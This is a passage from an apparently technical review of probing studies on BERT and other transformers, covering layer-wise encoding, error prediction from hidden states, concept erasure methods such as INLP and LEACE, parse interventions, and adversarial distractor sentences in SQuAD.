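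Research on larger models suggests a third possibility, in which earlier layers encode the correct answer and later layers suppress it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used the logit lens on language models that miscounted the letters in words, to find where they suppressed the correct count. In BERT, the correct token would have the highest start score at layer 9, for example, but a wrong one would have overtaken it by layer 12. Neither of van Aken and colleagues' patterns covers this case.

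### Predicting errors from hidden states

Muttenthaler, Augenstein and Bjerva (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation for Question Answering with Transformers*, turned the visual impression into a number. They used DistilBERT, a version of BERT with six layers, and noticed that the tokens of an answer lay closer together when the model had answered correctly. For an answer of *T* tokens, they calculated the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

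$$c_n = \frac{2}{T(T-1)} \sum_{j<k} \frac{h_j^n \cdot h_k^n}{\lVert h_j^n \rVert\, \lVert h_k^n \rVert}$$

Before this step, PCA removed the directions that accounted for the last 5% of the variance. The measure requires at least two tokens, so it can't be applied to the single token "detention".

On the SQuAD test questions, the similarity was 0.02 to 0.03 higher for correct answers in layers 1 to 4, which is not statistically significant, and 0.09 to 0.10 higher in layers 5 and 6. On SubjQA, a set of questions about opinions in reviews, the difference was significant from layer 4 onwards. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that errors start at layer 4, but their SQuAD test results support this only for the last two layers.

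They then trained a small network to predict whether the model's answer was correct. As a baseline, they used simple features such as the length of the answer and its word overlap with the question, along with the similarity of question and answer in the last layer. These are the macro F1 scores, with the best version of the cosine features for each dataset:

| Input | SQuAD | SubjQA |
|---|---|---|
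| None (always the more common outcome) | 45.65 | 42.11 |
| Simple features | 87.23 | 61.90 |
| Cosine features | 63.63 | 69.36 |
| Both | 88.43 | 76.42 |

On SQuAD, the hidden-state measure adds 1.2 points to the score from features that are mostly available without it. On SubjQA it adds 14.5, so it may be more useful where surface clues are weak. Muttenthaler and colleagues also report 91.37% accuracy on SQuAD, but the baseline's macro F1 implies that about 84% of the test cases had the same outcome, so always guessing that outcome would be about 84% accurate.

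According to the paper, the cosine features come from the tokens of the true answer, which a deployed system wouldn't know. If the test inputs also came from the true answers, the scores are too optimistic. The method is also less unsupervised than the paper's title suggests, because the network learned from 700 SQuAD answers labelled as right or wrong.

*Controlling Risk* trains a convolutional network to recognise unreliable patterns in the start and end probabilities that its probes produce at every layer. One of its measures is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. On SQuAD questions that all have an answer, the AUC was 78.2% for BERT's own span probability, 83.9% for the average of three separately trained models, and 85.5% for the layer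 probes.

On SQuAD 2.0, the span probability reached 64.3% and the layer probes 69.6%. The convolutional network still reached 68.5% with a probe on the last layer alone. The intermediate layers therefore account for only 1 of the 5.2 points gained on this dataset, although the study credits them with "much richer information". Most of the improvement comes from using the whole distribution of last-layer scores instead of only the maximum.

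Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, asked the same question about six text-generating models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, from memory, without a passage. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then predicted whether the answer was correct. Its input was either the hidden state at the first output token, from the best layer, or a set of logit-lens measurements from all layers, such as how uncertain each layer's prediction was. The table gives percentages:

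| Model | More common outcome | Accuracy, hidden state | Accuracy, logit lens | AUC, hidden state | AUC, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 69.9 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 64.7 | 79.0 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 59.1 | 67.9 | 77.9 | 63.1 | 84.7 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 62.1 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 64.7 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5 | 78.5 | 77.4 | 61.6 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7 | 78.2 | 75.1 | 77.4 | 82.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5 | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 81.2 |

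The headline accuracy of about 75% is higher than that of always predicting the more common outcome, by an average of 11 points with hidden states and 14 points with the logit lens. Liu and colleagues say that hidden states do nearly as well as the logit lens. This is fair for accuracy in most of the models, but not for AUC, where the gap reaches 21.6 points.

Prediction from hidden states improves towards the later layers, while prediction from a single layer's logit-lens measurements works about as well in early layers as in late ones. Liu and colleagues take the early-layer result as a sign that information about correctness is available early, but a classifier can also do well on early layers by recognising the kinds of questions a model tends to get wrong, such as those about obscure people, before the model has produced any answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues' simple features show how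 well such indirect clues can predict correctness on SQuAD, and Liu and colleagues have no comparable baseline that uses only the question text.

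## Does the model use the information that probes find?

Probing alone can't show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Information is decodable from a layer if a probe can predict it from the hidden states better than suitable baselines can, but the model uses it only if changing it would change the output. For example, a classifier can predict from the hidden states whether a model's answer is correct without detecting anything that led the model to that answer.

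A linear probe can decode a property perfectly from a layer even if the span head does not use it. In an invented example, the last layer has two coordinates per token. The first measures how well the token answers the question, and the second is +1 for plural words and −1 for all others. *Detention* has the hidden state (3, −1), *countries* has (1, 1), and the start vector *S* is (2, 0). A probe with weights (0, 1) identifies plurals without error. The start scores, which are the dot products of the hidden states with *S*, are 6 for *detention* and 2 for *countries*. Setting the second coordinate to 0 for every token does not change them.

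Layer 12 can hold a lot of information that a probe finds but the model doesn't use. The span head uses only the directions of *S* and *E*, so a change at right angles to both cannot affect the answer. That leaves 766 of the 768 dimensions unused, and a probe that distinguishes 45 parts of speech in layer 12 almost certainly relies on some of them. In lower layers, whether the model uses the information is an open question, because the remaining blocks could use any direction. Control tasks test what the probe has memorised, and freezing or truncating layers shows which layers matter, but neither method shows which information the model uses.

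### Properties that the task didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built training sets in which a property such as verb tense could not help a model do the task. They started from MNLI, the sentence pairs on which Merchant and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, and kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of random MNLI pairs. They then probed both versions for the property, using different words in the probe's training and test data so that the probe could not rely on memorized words.

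The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of their networks, a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors, property varies | Pre-trained word vectors, property constant | Random initial vectors, property varies | Random initial vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
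| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant in training barely changed the probe's accuracy. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, since accuracy fell sharply without them, though it stayed above chance. The software used to sort the pairs matched existing labels for only 88 to 89% of sentences, so the training sets probably still contained some exceptions. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic task, in which the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units retained less information about it.

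None of these networks was BERT, but there is even more reason to expect BERT to carry unneeded information into question answering. Grammatical information helps it predict words in pre-training, and nothing in fine-tuning penalises keeping information that the new task doesn't need. Most of the grammatical information survives fine-tuning, as one would expect whether or not the answers depend on it.

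### Removing a property by projection

A more direct test is to remove a property from the hidden states and let the rest of the network continue. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a method for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove from each hidden state everything that the classifier reads.
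3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove what it reads as well, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most frequent label.

For a property with two values, the classifier has a single weight vector *w*, and the second step is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

so that $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every token. With more labels, the classifier has a weight vector for each, and one round can remove as many dimensions as there are labels.

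Here is an invented example with two nouns, two verbs and two dimensions:

| Token | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *detention* (noun, singular) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| *countries* (noun, plural) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| *is* (verb, singular) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| *are* (verb, plural) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

The classifier with the widest margin separates nouns from verbs by the first coordinate, so *w* = (1, 0), and the projection sets that coordinate to 0. The nouns still average higher than the verbs in the second coordinate, and a new classifier can get three of the four tokens right. Removing that direction too sets every vector to zero, which erases the part of speech but also unintentionally erases the difference between singular and plural.

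The method also leaves behind information that nonlinear classifiers can use. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from a set of word vectors in 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove a property from the last layer of pre-trained BERT-base. They then passed the altered hidden states to the output layer that predicts words and measured how often it still predicted the correct word. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. The input was unmasked, as in question answering, so BERT only had to reproduce the words it was given. It did so 94% of the time before any removal.

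| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

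Removing the coarse parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and the effect of removal were almost uncorrelated; the rank correlation had a magnitude of about 0.09 (the paper prints 8.5, evidently on a scale of 100).

This correlation is weak evidence of a general rule because it rests on only six properties, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the effects aren't comparable when the number of removed directions differs so much. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of 768 dimensions, after which hardly any network could work normally. Phrase boundaries are a better example of information that a probe can find, with about 85% accuracy, but that the output layer evidently doesn't need. Earlier layers might need it, though, since removing phrase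 boundaries from the middle layers lowered accuracy when the input word was masked.

Another control tested whether INLP had removed more than intended. Elazar and colleagues attached the correct label to each altered vector and retrained the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the labels could make up for the loss. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too.

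They also removed properties from lower layers and let the later layers process the result. For unmasked input, removing coarse part-of-speech information did the most damage in layer 11, where word accuracy was 41 points lower than after random removal. For masked input, it did the most damage in layer 12 and in the layers around and including layer 3. Part of speech comes first in the order that Tenney and colleagues found, but that order shows where a property becomes readable. Part of speech can be easy to read in layer 1 and still affect the output most in layer 11.

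### Erasure in one step

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a formula. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean hidden state. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for the nouns is its score for their mean hidden state. If the nouns and verbs have the same mean, their average scores are also the same, and for any convex loss, such as the usual log loss, varying the scores around that average cannot lower the average loss.

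The method, which has the same name as the paper, therefore needs to remove only the differences between class means. It does so with the smallest possible change to the hidden states:

$$r(h) = h - V^{+} Q\, V (h - \bar h)$$

*V* rescales the centred hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions (whitening), *Q* keeps only the directions in which the rescaled class means differ, and $V^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. In the example above, LEACE moves *detention* and *is* to (1, 0), and *countries* and *are* to (1, 2). This makes nouns and verbs indistinguishable but leaves singular and plural two units apart, whereas INLP destroyed both distinctions. Projecting out the difference between the class means would also have hidden the part of speech, but with a mean squared change of 2.5, compared with 2 for LEACE. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a 2022 paper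 on such single projections, found that one of them hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT-base with 18 tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier able to do better than always guessing the most frequent tag. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, whereas the damage from LEACE was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 may therefore come from the other information that INLP destroyed. Elazar's team had already found a peak at layer 11 with INLP, but only after subtracting the damage caused by removing random dimensions.

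These experiments measured word prediction. They don't show whether a BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD needs part-of-speech information to find an answer, because the span head uses different directions in the hidden states from the layer that predicts words.

### Changing the parse behind an answer

For question answering, a more informative test is to replace one value of a property with another and check whether the answer changes to match. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) did this with ambiguous sentences. In "The girl saw the boy with the telescope", either the girl or the boy may have the telescope, depending on whether "with the telescope" modifies *saw* or *boy*. If BERT relies on the parse to answer "Who had the telescope?", moving its hidden states towards one parse should make the matching answer more likely.

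They used Hewitt and Manning's structural probes, which predict distances and depths in the parse tree, and added versions of the distance probe with two and three layers. For a trained probe *p* and a desired parse *s′*, they started from the original hidden states and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the probe's loss *L*:

$$h' \leftarrow h' - \eta\, \nabla_{h'} L\big(p(h'), s'\big)$$

Here η sets the step size, which the actual optimiser, Adam, also adapts. The weights of the probe and BERT stay fixed, and only the hidden states change. Once the loss stopped improving, Tucker and colleagues passed the new states through the remaining blocks. They trained probes for each of BERT-large's 25 layers (the embeddings and 24 blocks).

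The method worked on a model trained to predict masked words. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling", the missing word is *was* if only the dog was falling and *were* if both the boy and the dog were. With the three-layer distance probe, changes toward the plural parse significantly raised the probability of plural verbs in layers 6 to 14 and some others, and the two parses had significantly different effects in layers 4 to 21. Changes based on the depth probe had no consistent effect.

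The model fine-tuned on SQuAD responded differently. Tucker and colleagues tested it on 144 sentences like the one about the telescope and 192 like "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", where the question is who was desperate. They measured the probability that the answer began in the first noun phrase. The layer at which they inserted the new states made more difference than the chosen parse, and no probe produced a consistent effect. Yet the probes also recovered the parse well from this model, and the altered states did encode the intended trees. The researchers concluded that the model may not use the syntactic information that the probes detect, but acknowledged that the null result couldn't prove this.

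Tucker and colleagues argue that their changes differ from adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where a tiny, meaningless change to the input flips the output, because they move the states only between valid readings of the sentence. Comparing two parses is a further safeguard, since there is no reason to expect a change that merely disrupted the network to favour *were* with one parse and *was* with the other.

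### Redundant copies

*When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) examined another possible explanation for the null result. A hidden state may encode the same parse more than once, and the probe may use one copy while the model uses another. Suppose two coordinates are both +1 for one parse and −1 for the other. The probe has weights (0, 1), and the next block uses only the first coordinate. Updating the hidden state with the probe's gradient changes it from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The probe now predicts the other parse, but the model's output stays the same even though the model uses the copy of the parse in the first coordinate.

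They first checked for redundancy by splitting the 768 coordinates of layer 4 into halves and estimating how much information each contained about a word's depth in the parse tree. In the question-answering model, the halves contained 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information, about 1.44 bits) and the whole vector contained 2.8, so either half was almost as informative as both together. This doesn't prove that the layer holds two copies that later blocks can use, because mutual information includes anything that could be extracted with unlimited computation. However, Durrani and colleagues had found that even the least useful 5% of BERT's coordinates were enough to tag parts of speech, which also suggests redundancy.

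Tucker and colleagues solved this problem with dropout, which switches off a random subset of the probe's inputs during training. Because any coordinate might be missing, the probe has to learn to use every copy of the information, so its gradient changes all of them. In the example, the gradient of a probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) changes both coordinates. They turned dropout off when they altered the hidden states.

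With these probes, changing the parse did change the predictions of a BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. The effect was clearest in 256 prompts that paired a sentence such as "I saw the men and the women were tall" with the question of who was tall. At layer 2, the choice of parse shifted the predictions by at most 2% with an ordinary distance probe and by roughly 20% with a dropout rate of 0.5. The effects were smaller for the telescope sentences and for relative clauses like *who were desperate*, but in all three sets every dropout rate above zero gave a larger effect than no dropout. Interventions typically had more effect in earlier layers. The dropout probes were better at revealing what the model used, even though they predicted parses less accurately.

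The two studies differ in more than dropout. The later one used a smaller BERT, a different version of SQuAD, new sentences and up to 100 passes of probe training instead of 30. Tucker and colleagues note that the distance probe's effect shrank when they trained it for only 30 passes. The comparison between probes with and without dropout is sound because both were applied to the same model, but it doesn't show that the larger model in the 2021 study also used the parse.

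They then used the method to correct answers. "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green" has only one reading, because *was* requires a singular noun. On 288 prompts of this kind, moving the hidden states at layer 4 towards the correct parse generally improved the F1 score. On a separate validation set, dropout modestly raised the best F1 at that layer, from 73.4 to 75.8. Even a small improvement is valuable evidence that the model uses the parse information, because arbitrary damage to hidden states would rarely improve answers.

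The outputs of two models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another never shifted by more than 1%. Both models answered "entailment" to every prompt, so the parse may have been irrelevant to their answers, or their bias toward "entailment" may have been too strong for these changes to overcome.

### Sentences that share the question's words

Even a model that responds to a changed parse may answer most SQuAD questions by simpler means. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by changing the passage instead of the hidden states. They added a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their procedure works as follows:

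1. Replace names, numbers, nouns and adjectives with related words or opposites, so that *ABC* becomes *NBC* and *domestic* becomes *foreign*.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the correct one, here *Central Park*.
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and reject sentences that contradict the correct answer.

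The full attack tries up to five versions of the added sentence on a model and keeps the most damaging one. Across sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of this drop came from picking the worst of several attempts, since it fell only to 89.2 with one randomly chosen sentence per passage. When the four main models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. One of these models also withstood the attack more often when the question shared a phrase with the original passage. Four consecutive words of the question appeared in the original passage in 41.5% of the model's successes and 21.0% of its failures. These models evidently depended heavily on matching words.

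Training on such examples helped less than it first appeared to. Retraining raised a model's F1 on the attack from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the beginning of the passage and used different false answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original model's 34.3. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

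All sixteen models predate BERT, so these scores don't measure how easily BERT is misled. The best system that Jia and Liang cite scored 84.7 F1 on the ordinary test, compared with 91.2 for humans. A year later, BERT-large almost matched the human score, but a higher score on ordinary passages doesn't show that a model has stopped relying on overlap. Researchers have also made the tests harder. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) lists a more varied version of the attack and SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions penalise a model for marking a span just because it looks plausible. The BERT that responded to changed parses had trained on SQuAD 2.0, which may be part of why it behaved differently.

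Such passages would also improve the test for supporting facts. If a probe labelled the added sentence as the supporting fact, the probe would be detecting overlap. If BERT also took its answer from that sentence, overlap would be a likely cause.

### Damage, repair and unnatural states

Removing one property often removes others that correlate with it. Random removal controls for this only in part, because it matches the number of directions but not how much the hidden states vary along them. LEACE limits the damage, and for a property with two values it removes at most one direction after whitening, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. A newer method, SPLINCE, also preserves the relation between the hidden states and the labels of the main task. If *Z* is the property to remove and *Y* the task label, it looks for a matrix *P* with

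$$\mathrm{Cov}(Ph, Z) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Ph, Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(h, Y)$$

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives LEACE and SPLINCE from a common framework. SPLINCE suits applications that must hide one property, such as gender, while keeping everything useful for another decision. Its drawback as a test of what BERT uses is that, if *Y* marks the start of the answer, it protects the signal whose loss would show that the property mattered.

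An erased property may also remain readable. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for verbs, while for nouns it is 1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, as LEACE requires, yet a random noun scores higher than a random verb two thirds of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that equal averages don't rule out such a difference in ranking. A property that is unreadable across a whole dataset can also be readable within one group, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained some of their classifiers on one profession at a time when removing gender from biographies. For BERT, the relevant group might be the candidate answers to a *who* question. Linear methods also don't guarantee the removal of nonlinear information, which later blocks can use. *LEACE* conjectures that removing it without damage is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

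Later layers can also recover information that an intervention removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about the 12 parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, with unmasked input, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. When they erased it from the upper layers, scores fell by 17 to 46 points. An intervention may therefore have little effect on the output even if the model uses the property, because later layers may recover it, perhaps from neighbouring tokens.

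To prevent such repair, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer in turn and fits each eraser to the states left by the earlier erasures. The paper tests it on models that generate text. In LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, so the measured importance of parts of speech still depends on the erasure method.

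Scrubbing every layer also pushes the hidden states further from those the network normally computes. In Pythia 12B, another of these models, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, although predicting each token from its frequency alone would give a loss of only 2.66. Losing information about parts of speech shouldn't make a model worse than that, so some of the damage probably came from states that its blocks had never processed. Tucker and colleagues found that their strongest changes with the highest dropout rates made answers worse, and suspected the same cause.

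Erasing a property at one layer may understate its importance because later layers can recover it, while erasing it at every layer may overstate its importance. Both tests could be run on a BERT fine-tuned for SQuAD, using answer F1 as the measure and random erasures for comparison. The results would give a range for how much the model's answers depend on a property such as question type.

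## Do the findings hold for other transformers?

Most of today's large language models are decoders. These transformers learn by predicting the next token, and each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. BERT is an encoder, so each token can also use information from the tokens after it. Van Aken and colleagues compared BERT with one decoder, the small version of GPT-2, which has 12 blocks and 117 million parameters. They concluded that their findings hold for other transformers as well, but the comparison provides very little support for that conclusion.

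### One plot of GPT-2

After fine-tuning, GPT-2 scored 74.9 on SQuAD, 13 points below BERT-base and slightly below the older baseline. On the bAbI puzzles it beat BERT with a nearly perfect 99.9. In every layer except the embeddings, the first block and the last block, its first token lay apart from all the others, so the plots showed two groups, that token and everything else. Van Aken and colleagues left the first token out before they looked for other groups.

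Van Aken and colleagues' GPT-2 example shows the model's last layer on the puzzle about Emily. GPT-2 separates the question and "Wolves are afraid of cats" from the other text, as BERT does. But it also separates "Sheep are afraid of wolves", which isn't needed for the answer, and it keeps *cats* with the rest of its sentence. The researchers ran no probes on GPT-2 and left them to future work.

GPT-2 reads from left to right, and the input gives the question first, then the passage, where "Emily is a wolf" is only the sixth sentence. The hidden states of the first two sentences therefore can't contain the information that Emily is a wolf, in any layer. Those two sentences stand apart in the plot, so there must be another reason, such as their position or the words *afraid of*. GPT-2 also couldn't have marked *cats* in the first sentence as the answer except by guessing. One of the two output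 layers that Van Aken and colleagues used for bAbI chooses from a fixed list of answers, which doesn't require any token in the passage to stand out. The plot is therefore no evidence that GPT-2 goes through BERT's phases, and only very weak evidence that it doesn't.

### BERT in Dutch

Models more similar to BERT give a better test of the findings about pre-trained BERT. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) probed BERTje, a BERT pre-trained on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, pre-trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They tested both models on six Dutch datasets covering parts of speech, dependencies, names and coreference. Their edge probe isn't linear, because it processes each span with a small recurrent network.

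De Vries and colleagues found roughly the order that Tenney and colleagues had reported for English, with parts of speech early and coreference late. The match is looser than this suggests, because De Vries and colleagues describe the English order as having named entities before dependencies, whereas the abstract of Tenney and colleagues puts dependencies first. Earlier work on English had already found that the order of these two is sensitive to the length of the examples.

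When the probes received a weighted mix of all the layers, the largest weights fell on layers 5 to 9 of 12, and the weights declined towards the last layer. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the last layers of a pre-trained BERT return to representing individual words because the output layer has to predict words. Multilingual BERT's weights peaked at earlier layers than BERTje's on every task, although both have the same number of layers. BERTje's probes also gave more weight to layer 0, except on coreference. Multilingual BERT shares its word pieces among many languages, so a single piece provides less information about a Dutch word.

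Average accuracy can peak at one layer while scores for individual parts of speech follow different patterns. De Vries and colleagues trained 26 single-layer probes for parts of speech, one for each of the 13 layers in both models. For 85% of the test words, all 26 probes were correct, which left 1,720 words to examine. Scores for conjunctions, pronouns and other small closed classes rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Scores for verbs kept rising through more layers than scores for nouns. In the upper layers, the probes identified adjectives and adverbs less accurately and confused nouns with adjectives more often.

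The predicted part of speech of a single word could change back and forth between layers. The probes for BERTje classified *Duitstalig* ("German-speaking") as an adjective in the lowest and highest layers, but as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Each layer had its own probe, so some of these changes may come from the probes and not from BERTje. Even so, the term "the part-of-speech layer" only summarises results for many words, whose parts of speech become identifiable at different layers.

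De Vries and colleagues studied two models with BERT's architecture and did not fine-tune either for question answering. Their results extend the account of pre-trained BERT to a related language. Evidence about other architectures comes from newer work.

### Middle layers and last layers

The ten models that Tikhomirova and Wulff probed for properties of words were five encoders and five decoders. The encoders have 24 layers and 300 to 570 million parameters. The decoders have 24 to 64 layers and 14 to 32 billion parameters. If every layer were equally likely to be the best one, the last fifth of the layers would win about 20% of the time. These are the shares they found:

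| Models | Best layer in the last fifth, by *R*² | Best layer in the last fifth, by selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 29.7% | 7.4% |
| Decoders | 0.5% | 0.9% |

In the decoders, the last layers are almost never the best place to read these properties, whichever measure one uses. In the encoders, the best layer by plain *R*² falls in the last fifth more often than chance would predict. Tikhomirova and Wulff conclude that final layers are rarely optimal in either architecture. Their results support this for the decoders, but for the encoders the conclusion rests mainly on their unusual version of selectivity. The losses in the last fifth are also small, with *R*² falling short of its best value by an average of 0.027 in encoders and 0.051 in decoders.

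The order in which the properties appear is more stable across models than their exact depth. Word frequency was readable in early layers, and the concreteness and pleasantness of a word's meaning were readable later. Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated each property's average depth in each model and correlated the rankings. For words in natural sentences, the correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs with the same architecture. They attribute the difference between encoders and decoders to architecture. However, even the smallest decoder has more than twenty times as many parameters as any of the encoders, and the models also differ in their training after pre-training, so size or training could explain some of the difference.

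Another experiment helps explain why a middle layer may be best before fine-tuning and the last layer afterwards. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) probed an image model before and after fine-tuning it on new data. When the new data differed greatly from the pre-training data, intermediate layers gave the best results before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily up to the last layers. BERT shows the same pattern on SQuAD, where supporting facts become easiest to detect in layers near the top and parts of speech become slightly harder to detect there. The last layers seem to specialise in whatever output the most recent training required, whether a word, an image class or an answer span.

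### A location inside the block

Odonnat and colleagues' main experiment compared locations within each transformer block as well as across layers. Probes usually take the output of a whole block, but they probed eight vectors per block: the outputs of the two normalisations, the attention step, the two matrix multiplications and the activation function in the feed-forward step, and the two residual additions. They ran more than 144,000 linear probes, about 90,000 on 15 image models and over 54,000 on nine language models. The language models, all decoders, were probed on 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages, at an average of about 250 locations per model and task. For each text, the probe received the average over all tokens.

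The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Second normalisation" is the vector that enters the feed-forward step.

| Model | Last block, output | 60% depth, output | 60% depth, second normalisation | Best location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
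| Llama3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

Probing the output of a block at 60% depth instead of the last block gains little, and with Llama3 1B it lowers the score by a point. Probing the second normalisation at the same depth gains 2.44 points on average. Choosing the best layer for block outputs achieves only 39.3% of the possible gain, so a curve that varies only the layer misses most of the improvement.

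Odonnat and colleagues chose the 60% mark after seeing these results and tested it on the same models and tasks, so the gain is a somewhat optimistic estimate. Still, the best depth stayed between 50% and 70% in all three model families. In a 12-block network, 60% would be block 7, well inside the range that de Vries and colleagues found for Dutch.

How much of this applies to BERT is uncertain, because the language models normalise a vector before each step, while BERT does so after each residual addition. BERT's closest equivalent to the output of the second normalisation is $u_i$, the vector that passes from the attention step to the feed-forward step. Neither Van Aken and colleagues nor Tenney and colleagues probed it. Part of the advantage may also come from normalisation itself, because normalising vectors before averaging them stops a token with a very long vector from dominating the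 average. BERT's block outputs are already normalised, so there may be less to gain.

In the image models, the best location was instead the activation function in the feed-forward step. It gave the best results in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, most often in the last block. A location that works well for language therefore does not necessarily work well in other transformers.

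### What else moves the best layer

The way a probe combines the tokens can matter as much as the model. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) probed 25 models, with 66 to 581 million parameters, on 13 datasets. The best layer was early in the network in 61.1% of runs when the probe received the mean of all tokens, but late in 66.8% when it received only the CLS token.

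This difference is unsurprising given BERT's design. At layer 0 the CLS vector is the same for every input because its token, segment and position are always the same. The transformer blocks then have to add information from the other tokens. The mean of the token vectors at layer 0 already includes every word, which is often enough to judge whether a film review is favourable. Van Aken and colleagues' probes learn their own weighted average of the tokens in a span. A probe for question type that used only the CLS token might well have peaked in a later layer of the same model.

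The best-performing layer also depends on the training objective. Encoders trained to predict masked words, as BERT is, did best in the late-middle layers. Sentence encoders, which learn to place sentences with similar meanings close together, did best at the last layer if the probe used the CLS token or the last token, but at an early layer if it used the mean of all tokens. Models with both an encoder and a decoder, such as T5, did best at early layers on classification and at later layers on multiple-choice questions.

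Across 383 combinations of encoder, dataset and probe settings, the last layer was best in 23.5%, and on average it was 3.0 points below the best layer. Batra and colleagues recovered 1.2 of these points with a score that picks a layer from the shape of its vectors, without labels. By design, the score also favors layers at about 80% depth, so it doesn't independently confirm that late-middle layers are best.

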